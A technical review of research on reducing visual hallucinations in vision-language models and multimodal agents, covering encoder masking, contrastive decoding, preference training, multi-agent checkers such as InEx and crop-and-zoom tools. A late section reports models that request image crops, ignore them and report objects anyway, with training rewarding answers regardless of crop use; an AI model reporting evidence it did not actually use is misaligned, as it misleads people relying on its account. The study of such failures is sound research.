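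Kim, Yoon and Kong apply this approach to agents in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations for Reliable Multimodal Agents*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They address the case where an agent relies on a vision-language model to describe its surroundings and calls the wrong tool because the description includes an object that isn't there. Their method changes the visual encoder, so it takes effect before the language model receives anything. *Focus Matters* (Kim, Yoon and Kong, 2026) gives the details and the measurements on captions.

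### Three phases of attention in the encoder

In each layer of the encoder, attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much information a visual token takes from each of the others. Kim and colleagues measured how concentrated the weights are by dividing the largest weight $M$ by the entropy $H$:

$$R = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i A_i \log A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the weight on token $i$. Entropy is high when the weights are even. If four tokens each get a weight of 0.25, $H$ is 1.39 and $R$ is 0.18. If one token gets 0.85 and the others get 0.05 each, $H$ falls to 0.59 and $R$ rises to 1.45.

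$R$ followed the same pattern in the encoders of LLaVA-1.5, Shikra, Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2-small. It was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. The researchers call these phases diffusion, focus and rediffusion. They set the boundaries by a rule of thumb based on where $R$ starts to rise.

A token's contribution to the next layer is its attention weight multiplied by its value, a vector that carries its content. In the focus phase most tokens get almost no attention, but the contribution of the least-attended tokens shrinks more slowly than their weights do, so a low weight can understate a token's importance.

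In a revised version of the paper, the researchers tested whether this residue matters. When they replaced the values of the least-attended quarter of tokens with an average value, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with an invented object fell from 45.0% to 30.8%. The share was 39.6% when they replaced a random quarter and 42.4% when they replaced the most-attended quarter. In the early and late phases, choosing the least-attended tokens had no statistically significant advantage. When they multiplied the least-attended tokens' contribution in the focus phase by five, nearly half of all the objects the model mentioned were invented.

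These controls make it unlikely that the result is just a side effect of disturbing the encoder. However, some of the neglected tokens evidently carry information about real objects. Replacing 40% of the tokens reduced invented objects further, but F1, which also penalises leaving out real objects, dropped from 74.1 to 69.1.

### Choosing which tokens to keep

The original version of the method masks tokens completely instead of averaging them. Keeping only the most-attended tokens could leave many near-copies of the same patch, so the method looks for a set that is both important and varied. A token's importance $q_i$ is the total attention it receives in the layers just before the focus phase. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. These combine into a matrix

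$$L_{ij} = q_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j .$$

A determinantal point process, a tool for picking varied subsets, gives the highest probability to the set of tokens whose part of this matrix has the largest determinant. For two tokens, the determinant is $q_i^2 q_j^2 (1 - S_{ij}^2)$, which is close to zero when the tokens are nearly identical.

Suppose two squares on a dog's back have importance 1.0 and 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95. A third square, showing a ball, has importance 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first dog square. The two dog squares score 0.08 as a pair, and the first dog square and the ball score 0.36. The method therefore keeps the first dog square and the ball, whereas ranking by attention would keep both dog squares.

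An exact search for the best set would take too long, so the program adds one token at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. It then sets the attention weights of all the other tokens to zero throughout the focus phase. For LLaVA-1.5, it calculates token importance from layers 7 to 11, masks tokens in layers 12 to 18 and suppresses 60% of the tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL, it suppresses 65%.

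The procedure needs no training and only one pass through the encoder. It increased the time per image on Qwen2.5-VL from 2.60 to 2.81 seconds. Adversarial Uncertainty Estimation, a 2025 method that finds unreliable tokens by repeatedly disturbing each image, reduced invented objects about as much but took 33.46 seconds per image. For an agent that takes a screenshot at each of 50 steps, the procedure would add about 11 seconds in total, while Adversarial Uncertainty Estimation would add about 26 minutes.

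### Results on captions and yes-or-no questions

Kim and colleagues had the models caption 500 photographs and answer POPE's questions about whether an object is present. The results below use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | F1 | POPE accuracy, random absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0% → 28.8% | 74.2 → 72.0 | 87.4% → 86.4% |
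| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.0% → 29.0% | 75.3 → 72.5 | 86.6% → 83.5% |
| Shikra-7B | 52.4% → 44.6% | 71.5 → 70.7 | 81.4% → 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% → 27.8% | 75.5 → 74.7 | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 28.6% → 27.0% | 76.3 → 76.1 | 94.3% → 94.1% |

The improvement is large for LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and small for the newer models. InternVL-2.5's gain of 1.6 points is eight captions out of 500. The method may help less with models that already make fewer of these errors.

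Accuracy on POPE fell in all fifteen comparisons, which cover five models and three ways of choosing the absent objects, though most of the losses are small. The researchers acknowledge that inventing fewer objects in a caption and judging correctly whether an object is present are related but different goals.

They also found that the language model paid more attention to the visual tokens after the masking, and took this as a sign that it relied more on the image. That inference is shaky because a model can apparently pay a lot of attention to the image and still invent an object. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and invented objects get nearly identical amounts of attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

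Researchers also disagree about which tokens cause hallucinations. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* attributes them to a few "blind tokens", usually in the background, that attract too much attention. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that removing 1.5% of the image tokens effectively mitigates hallucinations. These findings may be compatible with low-attention tokens also being harmful, since attention inside the encoder and attention inside the language model are different quantities. But a developer can't take either "more attention is better" or "less is better" as a rule.

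### Contrastive decoding: subtracting what the model expects

An older line of work leaves the encoder unchanged and changes how the model picks its words. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from 2023, runs the model once on the clear image and once on a distorted copy. The model depends more on its language prior when the image is distorted, so a word that becomes more likely with the distorted copy is suspect.

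Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a formula that covers many methods of this type:

$$s(w) = a \log p_{+}(w) - b \log p_{-}(w), \qquad w \in \mathcal{V},$$

where $p_{+}(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ with the clear image, $p_{-}(w)$ is its probability with the distorted one, $a$ and $b$ set the strength, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of words the method allows.

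Suppose a model has written "Next to the plate lies a" about a photograph that shows a napkin but no fork. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the score of each candidate next word is the logarithm of $p_{+}^2/p_{-}$, so the method chooses the word with the largest ratio.

| Next word | Clear image, $p_{+}$ | Blurred image, $p_{-}$ | $p_{+}^2/p_{-}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.36 |
| napkin | 0.46 | 0.299 | 0.71 |
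| ladder | 0.04 | 0.001 | 1.60 |

The contrast ranks "napkin" above "fork", as intended, but it ranks "ladder" above both because the probability of "ladder" with the blurred image is tiny. Methods of this kind therefore add a plausibility constraint. If the constraint excludes every word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability, the cut-off is 0.05, which removes "ladder", and the model writes "napkin".

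Contrast helps only if the error comes from the model's expectations. Suppose the first digit on the invoice is 1, but the agent misreads the clear screenshot and gives 7 a probability of 0.55 and 1 a probability of 0.45. If a blurred copy makes the two equally likely, the formula raises the probability of 7, the wrong digit, to 0.60.

### The dispute over decoding gains

VCD's reputation was based largely on its POPE scores. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls these results "highly misleading" and concludes that VCD and similar methods fail to address hallucination.

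A yes-or-no test could mislead, because a model can score higher just by saying "yes" less often. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them about objects that are present. If it says "yes" to 48 of the present objects and 20 of the absent ones, it scores 78%. If "yes" then becomes slightly less likely on every question, whatever the image shows, the model might say "yes" to 45 present objects and 10 absent ones. Its accuracy would rise to 85%, even though it uses the image no better than before. Early models said "yes" far too often, so almost any push towards "no" would have raised their scores. Huang recommends reporting the share of "yes" answers alongside precision and recall, which would expose such a shift.

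*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) extends the criticism to free descriptions. It finds that the change the contrast makes to the scores carries no information about whether a question concerns a hallucinated object. This holds at every layer, including those that already contain information about whether the object is present. The paper attributes the improvement in free descriptions entirely to the plausibility constraint.

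A model that samples words at random will sometimes write "ladder" in the example above. Removing unlikely words prevents that without any contrast, and greedy decoding would too. The paper therefore recommends that researchers compare their methods with greedy decoding and with controls that alter the scores without using structure from the image.

Kim and colleagues' baselines support this demand. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, 46.2% of captions contained an invented object with VCD, compared with 45.0% with plain greedy decoding. POPE accuracy with random absent objects was 83.7% with VCD and 87.4% with greedy decoding. VCD was also worse on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Shikra.

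There is some evidence on the other side. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, a benchmark that measures both the share of mentioned objects that are invented and the share of real objects that the model mentions. VCD lowers the invented share from 7.8% to 6.7%, but it also lowers coverage of real objects from 51.0% to 46.5%. On another caption test in the same paper, VCD does worse than the unmodified model. Given the lower coverage, even the favourable result is weak evidence that VCD makes the model use the image better.

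POPE's labelling errors add to the doubt, since correcting them changed the ranking of models. A difference of a point or two between decoding methods could disappear with better labels. The critics have the stronger case against VCD, but their evidence isn't conclusive for methods that use contrast more selectively.

### Steering the activations, or training them to be stable

Activation steering changes the vectors inside a model while it runs. In a simple version, researchers collect a model's activations on pairs of examples, such as faithful and unfaithful descriptions, and average the differences to get a direction $v$. When the model is in use, a program adds some of that direction to the current activation $h$:

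$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction depends on the examples, so it may reflect the topic or style of the faithful descriptions instead of their faithfulness. Huang recommends comparing the direction with random directions of the same size to check whether any disturbance of that strength would have the same effect.

The field has grown quickly. Of the 48 works on internal states in Huang's review, 29 date from 2026, although the review deliberately emphasises steering. Newer methods adapt the change to the current activation, or avoid directions that would disturb attention. Side effects remain a concern. In an early experiment on text, steering raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text.

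In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that slight disturbances of an image can greatly change the vectors that represent it, and that hallucination rates rise with this instability. Visual steering uses the same observation and corrects the vectors at every request. Sarker and colleagues' method, INFUSE, instead trains the model so that it needs no correction later.

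INFUSE makes 100 copies of each training image with random parts masked, averages their vectors, and trains the model to place the original image near that average. The error of an average over $K$ copies is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so using 100 copies gives a tenth of the error of using one. Training also moves the vectors of the model's own descriptions towards corrected captions and away from hallucinated ones, then aligns images with their captions.

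With 2,000 training examples, the share of invented objects on AMBER fell from 7.8% to 4.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 5.9% to 2.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a much more recent model. The Qwen result is encouraging because the relative reduction was large even though the model started with a lower rate. The researchers' mathematical analysis puts a limit on how far a disturbance can change the hallucination rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the rate will fall.

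Training a model to treat all the masked copies alike could make an agent less sensitive to the details a payment depends on. Hiding the first digit of 1,480 changes the amount, whereas a partly hidden sofa is still a sofa. INFUSE preserved performance on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, which is partly reassuring.

### Preference training on faithful and unfaithful descriptions

Preference training shows a model two descriptions of an image and adjusts it to favour the faithful one. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

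$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+})} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-})}\right),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the faithful description, $y^{-}$ the unfaithful one, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model it started from. Both probabilities depend on the image and the question. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference.

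At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "a plate with a napkin" and halves that of "a plate with a fork", the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.63. It would fall just as far if the first probability stayed the same and the second dropped to a quarter of its starting value. The DPO loss depends only on the size of the first ratio relative to the second, so a model can lower its loss without becoming any more likely to write the faithful description.

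The results on captions are among the strongest for any defence inside the model. In the comparison that Zhang and colleagues compiled, RLAIF-V, a 2025 method trained on feedback from other models, reduces the share of invented objects on AMBER to 2.9% with almost no loss of coverage. On a different caption test, 10.5% of RLAIF-V's responses contained an invented object, compared with 38.1% for LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier system trained on human feedback.

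The model learns to avoid the kinds of errors that the unfaithful descriptions in the pairs contain, such as invented forks and benches. Sarker and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with DPO and with INFUSE. INFUSE did better on 10 of 11 measures, which suggests that the pairs contain information that DPO doesn't use.

### When longer reasoning weakens attention to the image

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two openly available reasoning models, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, hallucinated more on AMBER than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ordinary model used for comparison. One would expect reasoning to help, because it lets a model describe the image in detail first. On 300 photographs, the reasoning models also gave much less of their attention to the visual tokens and more to text.

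Part of that shift may be arithmetic, because attention weights add up to 1 and added text takes a share of them. If a model gave all tokens equal weight, 576 visual tokens would get 85% of the attention beside 100 text tokens but only 34% beside 1,100. The higher hallucination rate is therefore stronger evidence that a model ignores the image than the smaller attention share, which is not proof by itself.

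Fang and colleagues also sorted answers by whether the reasoning before them contained a hallucination. Most answers were hallucinated when it did, a higher rate than the ordinary model's, and almost none were otherwise. The researchers treat this as evidence that errors in the reasoning cause errors in the answer. That is plausible, since the model uses its earlier reasoning to generate the answer, but a confusing photograph could also cause both errors.

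Their training method, C3PO, has two stages:

1. The model writes reasoning and answers for a set of images. A separate program scores each word of the reasoning for importance and deletes the lowest-scoring tenth. The model then trains on the shortened reasoning with its own original answers.
2. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL, receives the image, the question and the correct answer, and corrects the reasoning sentence by sentence. Preference training favours the corrected version over three worse ones: the original, one written with 30% of the image masked, and one written under an instruction to rely on expectations and partly ignore the image.

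The researchers drew the training data from 20,000 examples and tested five reasoning models with about 7 billion parameters each. They report that hallucinations fell across models and benchmarks, and that the first stage alone reduced them notably. That stage adds no new facts about the images, so its success is the paper's best evidence that superfluous text causes some of the hallucinations.

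An agent's history grows much as a chain of reasoning does. By its thirtieth step, an agent may have thousands of words of plans and notes beside the latest screenshot, and C3PO shortens only the reasoning. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) describes a tool from Los Alamos National Laboratory that could at least provide a warning. For each object a model mentions, the tool computes how strongly the model relied on its own earlier words. It doesn't correct anything, but an agent could look again before acting when the score is high.

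### Correcting a description phrase by phrase

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that models are more likely to invent objects later in a long response. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that errors peak at the beginning of each phrase, when the model has to choose what to mention next. Once it has written "a fork", the next few words mostly follow from that choice.

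Their method, phase-wise self-reward decoding, intervenes at these points. It uses a small reward model that scores how well a phrase matches the image. To train it without human labels, the researchers had the vision-language model write descriptions under normal and deliberately misleading conditions, then asked the same model whether each phrase fitted the original image.

For each new phrase, the program first tries several likely opening words and keeps the version with the highest reward. If that reward is above a threshold, the model moves on. Otherwise, the program applies contrastive decoding and estimates how strong the contrast should be to reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and the reward is 0.40 without contrast and 0.50 at a strength of 0.5. The reward has risen by 0.2 per unit of strength, so the program next tries a strength of 1.0. If the estimate is unreliable,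 the program keeps the best version so far.

The AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B allow comparison across lines of work. AvisC is the method from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*.

| Method | What it changes | Mentioned objects that are invented | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| VCD | Word choice, at every step | 6.7% | 46.5% |
| AvisC | Word choice, against "blind tokens" | 6.3% | 46.6% |
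| Phase-wise self-reward | Word choice, phrase by phrase | 3.9% | 48.2% |
| RLAIF-V | The model's weights, by preference training | 2.9% | 50.2% |

Phase-wise self-reward halves the share of invented content and loses less coverage than VCD, so it is stronger evidence for contrast than VCD is. But the method also tries several openings and picks the best, which could produce much of the gain without any contrast.

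The reward model learned from the judgements of the model it supervises, so, like other kinds of self-checking, it may approve errors that model fails to detect. If one digit is wrong in a phrase such as "an invoice for 7,480 euros", the rest of the phrase still matches the image, so the score for the whole phrase would have to drop sharply over that digit to stop the payment.

### From an invented object to a tool call

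In an object-triggered tool call, the agent calls a tool because the model reports a particular object. For example, an agent watching a conveyor belt might stop it whenever the model reports a person. The belt then stops needlessly if the model invents a person, and keeps running if the model overlooks a real one. Kim and colleagues report that their method improves reliability in such a setup, but their abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement or separate false calls from missed ones.

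The caption results suggest that the distinction matters. If F1 and the share of invented objects count the same mentions, LLaVA-1.5-7B without masking named about 65 of every 100 objects present and invented another 10. With 60% of the tokens masked, it named about 60 and invented 7. An agent that acted on every mention would therefore make three fewer false calls but miss five more real objects. The revised method, which averages a quarter of the tokens, did better, naming about 63 and inventing 7. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on the tool. Missing a person on a conveyor belt is far worse than stopping the belt unnecessarily, but for an agent that sends payments, a false call is usually worse.

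Instead of requesting a caption, an agent may also ask the model whether there is a person in the image. The masking made every model slightly less accurate on POPE, which tests this kind of question.

Many actions depend on something other than whether an object is present. The invoice agent needs to read a digit, and a screen agent needs to locate a button. Masking 60% of a 4,000-square screenshot in the focus phase would suppress 2,400 squares, possibly including the one with the "1" in 1,480. Kim and colleagues warn that their method can weaken signals needed for fine detail, and that neglected tokens may hold small but important evidence in more complex scenes.

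Averages also don't measure how far a single error can spread. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes how later agents accept one agent's false statement about an image as evidence, reading the text instead of checking the image. A defence that removes a third of the invented objects prevents a third of the wrong actions only if the removed errors were as likely as the others to trigger a tool call. If it mostly removes invented forks and benches from long captions, the number of wrong calls may hardly change.

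A more informative test would pair images that contain the trigger object with similar images that don't, and report the unsafe action rate and benign success for each tool. It would also need the kind of control that critics of contrastive decoding ask for, such as an unmodified model that calls the tool only when its confidence that the object is present exceeds a threshold, for example 80%. If the unmodified model makes equally few false calls and misses no more real objects, changing the encoder hasn't helped.

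## Several agents checking one image description: InEx

A model that changes its own attention or word choice still has to correct its errors with the same encoder that produced them. A separate checker is an alternative. *InEx* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches and needs no training. A vision-language model adjusts its attention while it writes an answer, and other agents then compare the answer with a caption and with an edited copy of the image. The defence is agent-based only in the sense that agents do the checking, because its tests end with an answer rather than an action.

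### Woodpecker: checking claims with an object detector

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, built an early system that corrects a finished description in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, lists the main objects in the description.
2. It writes questions about them, such as what colour each one is.
3. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds and counts the objects. A separate question-answering model, BLIP-2, answers the remaining questions from the image.
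4. The system turns the results into statements such as "There is no fork."
5. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites the description to fit these statements and adds each object's coordinates, so that a reader can check it.

On 300 POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects, Woodpecker raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 54.7% to 85.3% and mPLUG-Owl's from 62.0% to 86.3%. LLaVA, already at 86.0%, gained only five correct answers. After correction, all four models tested scored between 85.3% and 87.7%, which suggests that the detector largely determined the answers. In another test, Yin and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a program that always answers "Yes", and 79.2% of the corrected answers were still right.

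The detector's errors also affect the result. LLaVA's recall fell from 84.0% to 78.7%, so the corrected answers missed more of the objects that were present. Answers to questions about position improved little, which Yin and colleagues attribute partly to BLIP-2's weakness at spatial reasoning.

### The internal check in InEx

InEx starts earlier, while the model is still writing. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which calculate attention separately. InEx measures how widely a head spreads its attention over the text tokens and over the visual tokens, and takes the ratio of the two entropies:

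$$\text{TVER} = \frac{H(\text{text})}{H(\text{visual})}.$$

Yang and colleagues found that a high ratio predicted hallucination better than the other uncertainty measures they compared. When the ratio reaches 0.55, InEx feeds the visual tokens most relevant to the current word back into the model. It also ignores the heads above the threshold and computes a second set of word scores, $s'$, alongside the original scores $s$.

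If the two sets differ by less than 0.2 in total over the leading words, InEx adds them together. Otherwise it uses $2s - s'$, where $s$ is the original score and $s'$ is the score from the second set. Suppose the original scores are 2.2 for "fork" and 2.0 for "napkin", and the second set gives 1.9 and 2.6. The sets differ by 0.9, so the combined scores are 2.5 for "fork" and 1.4 for "napkin". The lead of "fork" grows from 0.2 to 1.1, although "napkin" scored higher with the extra visual information. Yang and colleagues intend this rule to give priority to the original scores when the two sets conflict, but it can also reinforce an error in those scores.

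The ratio may also depend on the length of the prompt. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens. With 576 visual tokens, the ratio is then 0.47 for 20 text tokens and 0.58 for 40, so a longer question about the same image could trigger the check.

### One question, followed through the rounds

Four agents carry out the rest of the procedure. The decision agent answers the question. A text checker compares the answer with a detailed caption of the image, an editing agent edits a copy of the image to fit the answer, and a visual checker compares the edited copy with the original. Yang and colleagues call the two checkers self-reflection agents.

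Suppose a photograph shows a plate with a folded napkin beside it and no fork, and the question is "What lies beside the plate?" The answers and the similarity score below are illustrative.

1. The decision agent answers "A fork."
2. The caption mentions a napkin but no fork, so the text checker rejects the answer and gives its reason.
3. The decision agent receives this feedback with the original image and answers "A fork on a napkin."
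4. The editing agent alters the photograph to match, which adds a fork.
5. The altered copy has a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The threshold is 0.9, so the visual checker rejects the answer and describes the problem.
6. The decision agent now answers "A folded napkin."
7. The caption supports this answer, and InEx returns it.

If the text checker had also rejected the last answer, a new round would have begun at step 3. The procedure stops when a checker accepts an answer or after a preset number of rounds. In the tests, accuracy levelled off at four rounds.

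The editing step is the most original part of InEx. A true answer should require little change to the picture, and a false one a visible change. That is plausible for a fork on a table, but changing the 1 in 1,480 to a 7 alters only a few pixels of a screenshot. The similarity would probably stay above 0.9, so the visual checker would accept the wrong amount.

Yang and colleagues describe the outcome as a consensus between text and vision, but their algorithm stops as soon as either checker accepts. If the caption in the example had also mentioned a fork, InEx would have returned the first answer without editing the image.

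### The gains of 4 to 27%

Yang and colleagues tested InEx on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and GLM-4V, which have 7 to 10 billion parameters. They used three hallucination benchmarks (POPE, CHAIR and HallusionBench) and five general ones. They compared InEx with OPERA, ICD and VCD, which all change how a single model chooses its words.

The stated gains of 4 to 27% are relative, not percentage points. On HallusionBench, for example, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 41.5% to 44.2%, a gain of 2.7 points, or 6.5%. The 27% figure probably comes from a mistake. The share of mentioned objects that are invented fell from 15.4% to 13.3%, but the paper's table gives the drop as 4.1 points, so either a score or the difference must be wrong. A drop of 4.1 points would be a relative improvement of about 27%, whereas the two scores imply 14%.

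The paper also has smaller inconsistencies, such as a reported average POPE accuracy of 88.73% for three results that average 88.07%. The improvement still looks real. InEx's POPE accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.33 points over 20 runs, and OPERA, the best competitor, averaged 84.14%.

The ablations, which test InEx with parts switched off, are more informative than the headline result. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and MMBench is a general multiple-choice test.

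| Parts switched on | POPE | VizWiz | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.83% | 50.00% | 62.80% |
| Internal check | 86.43% | 51.30% | 63.99% |
| Text checker | 83.20% | 45.90% | 63.08% |
| Visual checker | 85.20% | 49.70% | 63.71% |
| Internal check and text checker | 86.39% | 51.95% | 64.92% |
| Internal check and visual checker | 87.77% | 52.25% | 65.22% |
| Both checkers | 86.93% | 51.90% | 64.97% |
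| All three | 88.73% | 53.80% | 67.17% |

On POPE, the internal check alone produces 6.6 of the 8.9 points gained, so a single model achieves most of the improvement without other agents. On MMBench, it produces only 1.2 of 4.4 points. The two checkers without the internal check also produce most of the POPE gain, so the gains from the different parts overlap. On VizWiz, each checker used alone lowers the model's score, the text checker by 4.1 points.

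Yang and colleagues report no running times or costs. The text checker examines an answer from up to four perspectives, such as objects and colours, and combines three outputs. If it runs every perspective three times, one text check takes 12 model calls. On that assumption, a question that InEx settles at the first check takes 14 calls, including the caption and the first answer, and one that goes through four full rounds takes 70, plus four image edits and four image comparisons. That is slow for an agent that must interpret a new screenshot at every step.

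### When checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, they both miss 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, they both miss 10%, and the second checker is useless. For a miss rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two checkers' errors,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss 5.5% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, that is 55, compared with 10 if the checkers were independent and 100 if they were identical.

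This calculation assumes that an answer must pass both checkers, but InEx accepts it after one approval. If the decision agent repeats a wrong answer and the checkers err independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, compared with 10% for one checker used once. Requiring both approvals would reduce this to 1%, but would also reject more correct answers. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, two independent checkers would together reject almost 10%. For a payment that may be irreversible, the stricter rule is usually better.

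Checkers are likely to share errors when they share a model. *Evidence-Based Actor-Verifier Reasoning for Echocardiographic Agents* (Huang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for heart ultrasound in which one component answers and lists its evidence, a verifier examines both, and a third component may try again. All three use the same frozen multimodal model with small role-specific additions. The verifier receives the video, so it can look again, but if the shared model represents a valve badly, all three components may get it wrong.

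A second agent adds evidence if it obtains information the first one lacked. Woodpecker's detector processes the image independently, and a text reader or the accessibility tree could do the same for an invoice. An agent that receives only the first agent's description can find contradictions in it, but cannot discover that the amount was 1,480. A caption is a separate description of the image, but it may contain the same misreading if the same model writes it.

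The ablation results on POPE fit this account. With the internal check already on, adding the text checker changed accuracy from 86.43% to 86.39%, while adding the visual checker raised it to 87.77%. The text checker, which compares an answer with a caption, did help slightly on the other two benchmarks.

### What a model gains from zooming in

A model can also collect more evidence itself instead of relying on another agent. Some models request a crop of the image while they reason, receive an enlarged version as new visual tokens, and continue reasoning. A model could call an object detector in the same way, but most detailed tests are of cropping.

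Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, took 2,753 cases in which zooming into the correct region turned a wrong answer into a right one, and repeated the zoom with different kinds of crop. When the model first received an image with a seventeenth of the original pixels, enlarging the correct region of that same image fixed 47 to 73% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, while enlarging a random region fixed 1 to 3%. A second look can therefore help without new information, because enlargement spreads the same details over more tokens.

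New pixels were necessary in 23 to 50% of the cases at that resolution, and in 12 to 23% when the first image had a quarter of the original pixels. For text, the benefit of enlarging levelled off at about four times the original width and height, and going further made results worse. An agent that reads invoices should therefore crop from the original file, not from a shrunken screenshot, and enlarge the crop moderately.

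In these experiments the researchers supplied the correct region, but a working agent has to find it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 persistent errors in which Qwen2.5-VL had called the cropping tool. The crop was wrong in 52 cases. In 37 the crop contained enough evidence but the model still answered incorrectly, and in the other 10 the detail remained too hard to make out.

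Ma and colleagues tested two models throughout their training, with and without the tool, and attributed over 70% of the change in performance to improvement that also appeared without it, rather than to better use of the tool. Before this training, access to the tool raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL, which had already learned to use it during its original training, from 53.0% to 61.2%, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's from 48.4% to 42.2%.

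### Whether models use the crops they request

A model may also request a crop and then ignore it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested this by secretly replacing the first crop a model requested with either a crop centred on the object in question or a random crop without it. They then checked whether the model's next statement matched what the crop contained.

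| Model | Reports no object when it is there | Reports the object when it is absent | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes reported seeing the object almost regardless of the crop, while CodeV nearly always reported that it was missing. Yet DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV called the tool on more than 94% of questions, and access to it raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. A record of an agent zooming in on an invoice and then reporting a figure of 7,480 is therefore weak evidence that it read the figure from the enlarged image.

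The CodeV result is surprising because its developers had trained it to crop faithfully. *CodeV* (2025) counts a correct answer as faithful if GPT-4o judges that at least one crop contains the object. This measures whether the model looked in the right place, but not whether it used what was there. Zhao and colleagues' replacement test measures whether the model used the tool's result, much as MARCUS's check does for the original image.

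Crop size can also be a problem. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that DeepEyes often cropped regions too small to contain enough information, while PixelReasoner's larger crops included much irrelevant content.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are the cause. If a model can answer a question from the whole image, it earns the reward whether or not it uses the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V\*, a test of finding small details. Over the same period, the rate at which it reported objects that weren't in the crops rose from 51.7% to 100%.

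The FaithTwI model trains on questions that it answers more accurately with the correct crop than with the whole image alone. This set of questions changes as the model improves. Training also includes images with the relevant region hidden, where the correct response is that the question can't be answered. FaithTwI reached 90.1% on V\*, compared with 78.5% for the model it started from. When its own crop missed the object, it still reported the object 18.2% of the time, so an agent that pays bills would need a further check.

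### Errors that grow as agents exchange text

Adding agents can also make errors worse, because later agents build on an earlier agent's false description. *Visual Multi-Agent System* calls this hallucination snowballing. In tests with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the share of attention on visual tokens fell from 0.165 at the first agent's turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth.

Part of that drop may be arithmetic, as it is in long chains of reasoning, but the accuracy results are stronger evidence. Accuracy began to decline at about five turns, and after 20 turns the group did worse than a single agent. The later agents still had the image, so access to it isn't enough to prevent the decline if a model relies mainly on the messages.

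The proposed remedy, visual flow (ViF), passes some visual tokens from one agent to the next along with the text. It selects tokens whose attention rises and then falls in the model's middle layers. These tokens seem to matter, since blanking a quarter of them in those layers lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's POPE score from 85.2 to 52.9. Blanking a quarter of a random group lowered it only to 78.9. A small trained network combines the selected tokens with the instructions, and ViF shifts some attention from text to visual tokens.

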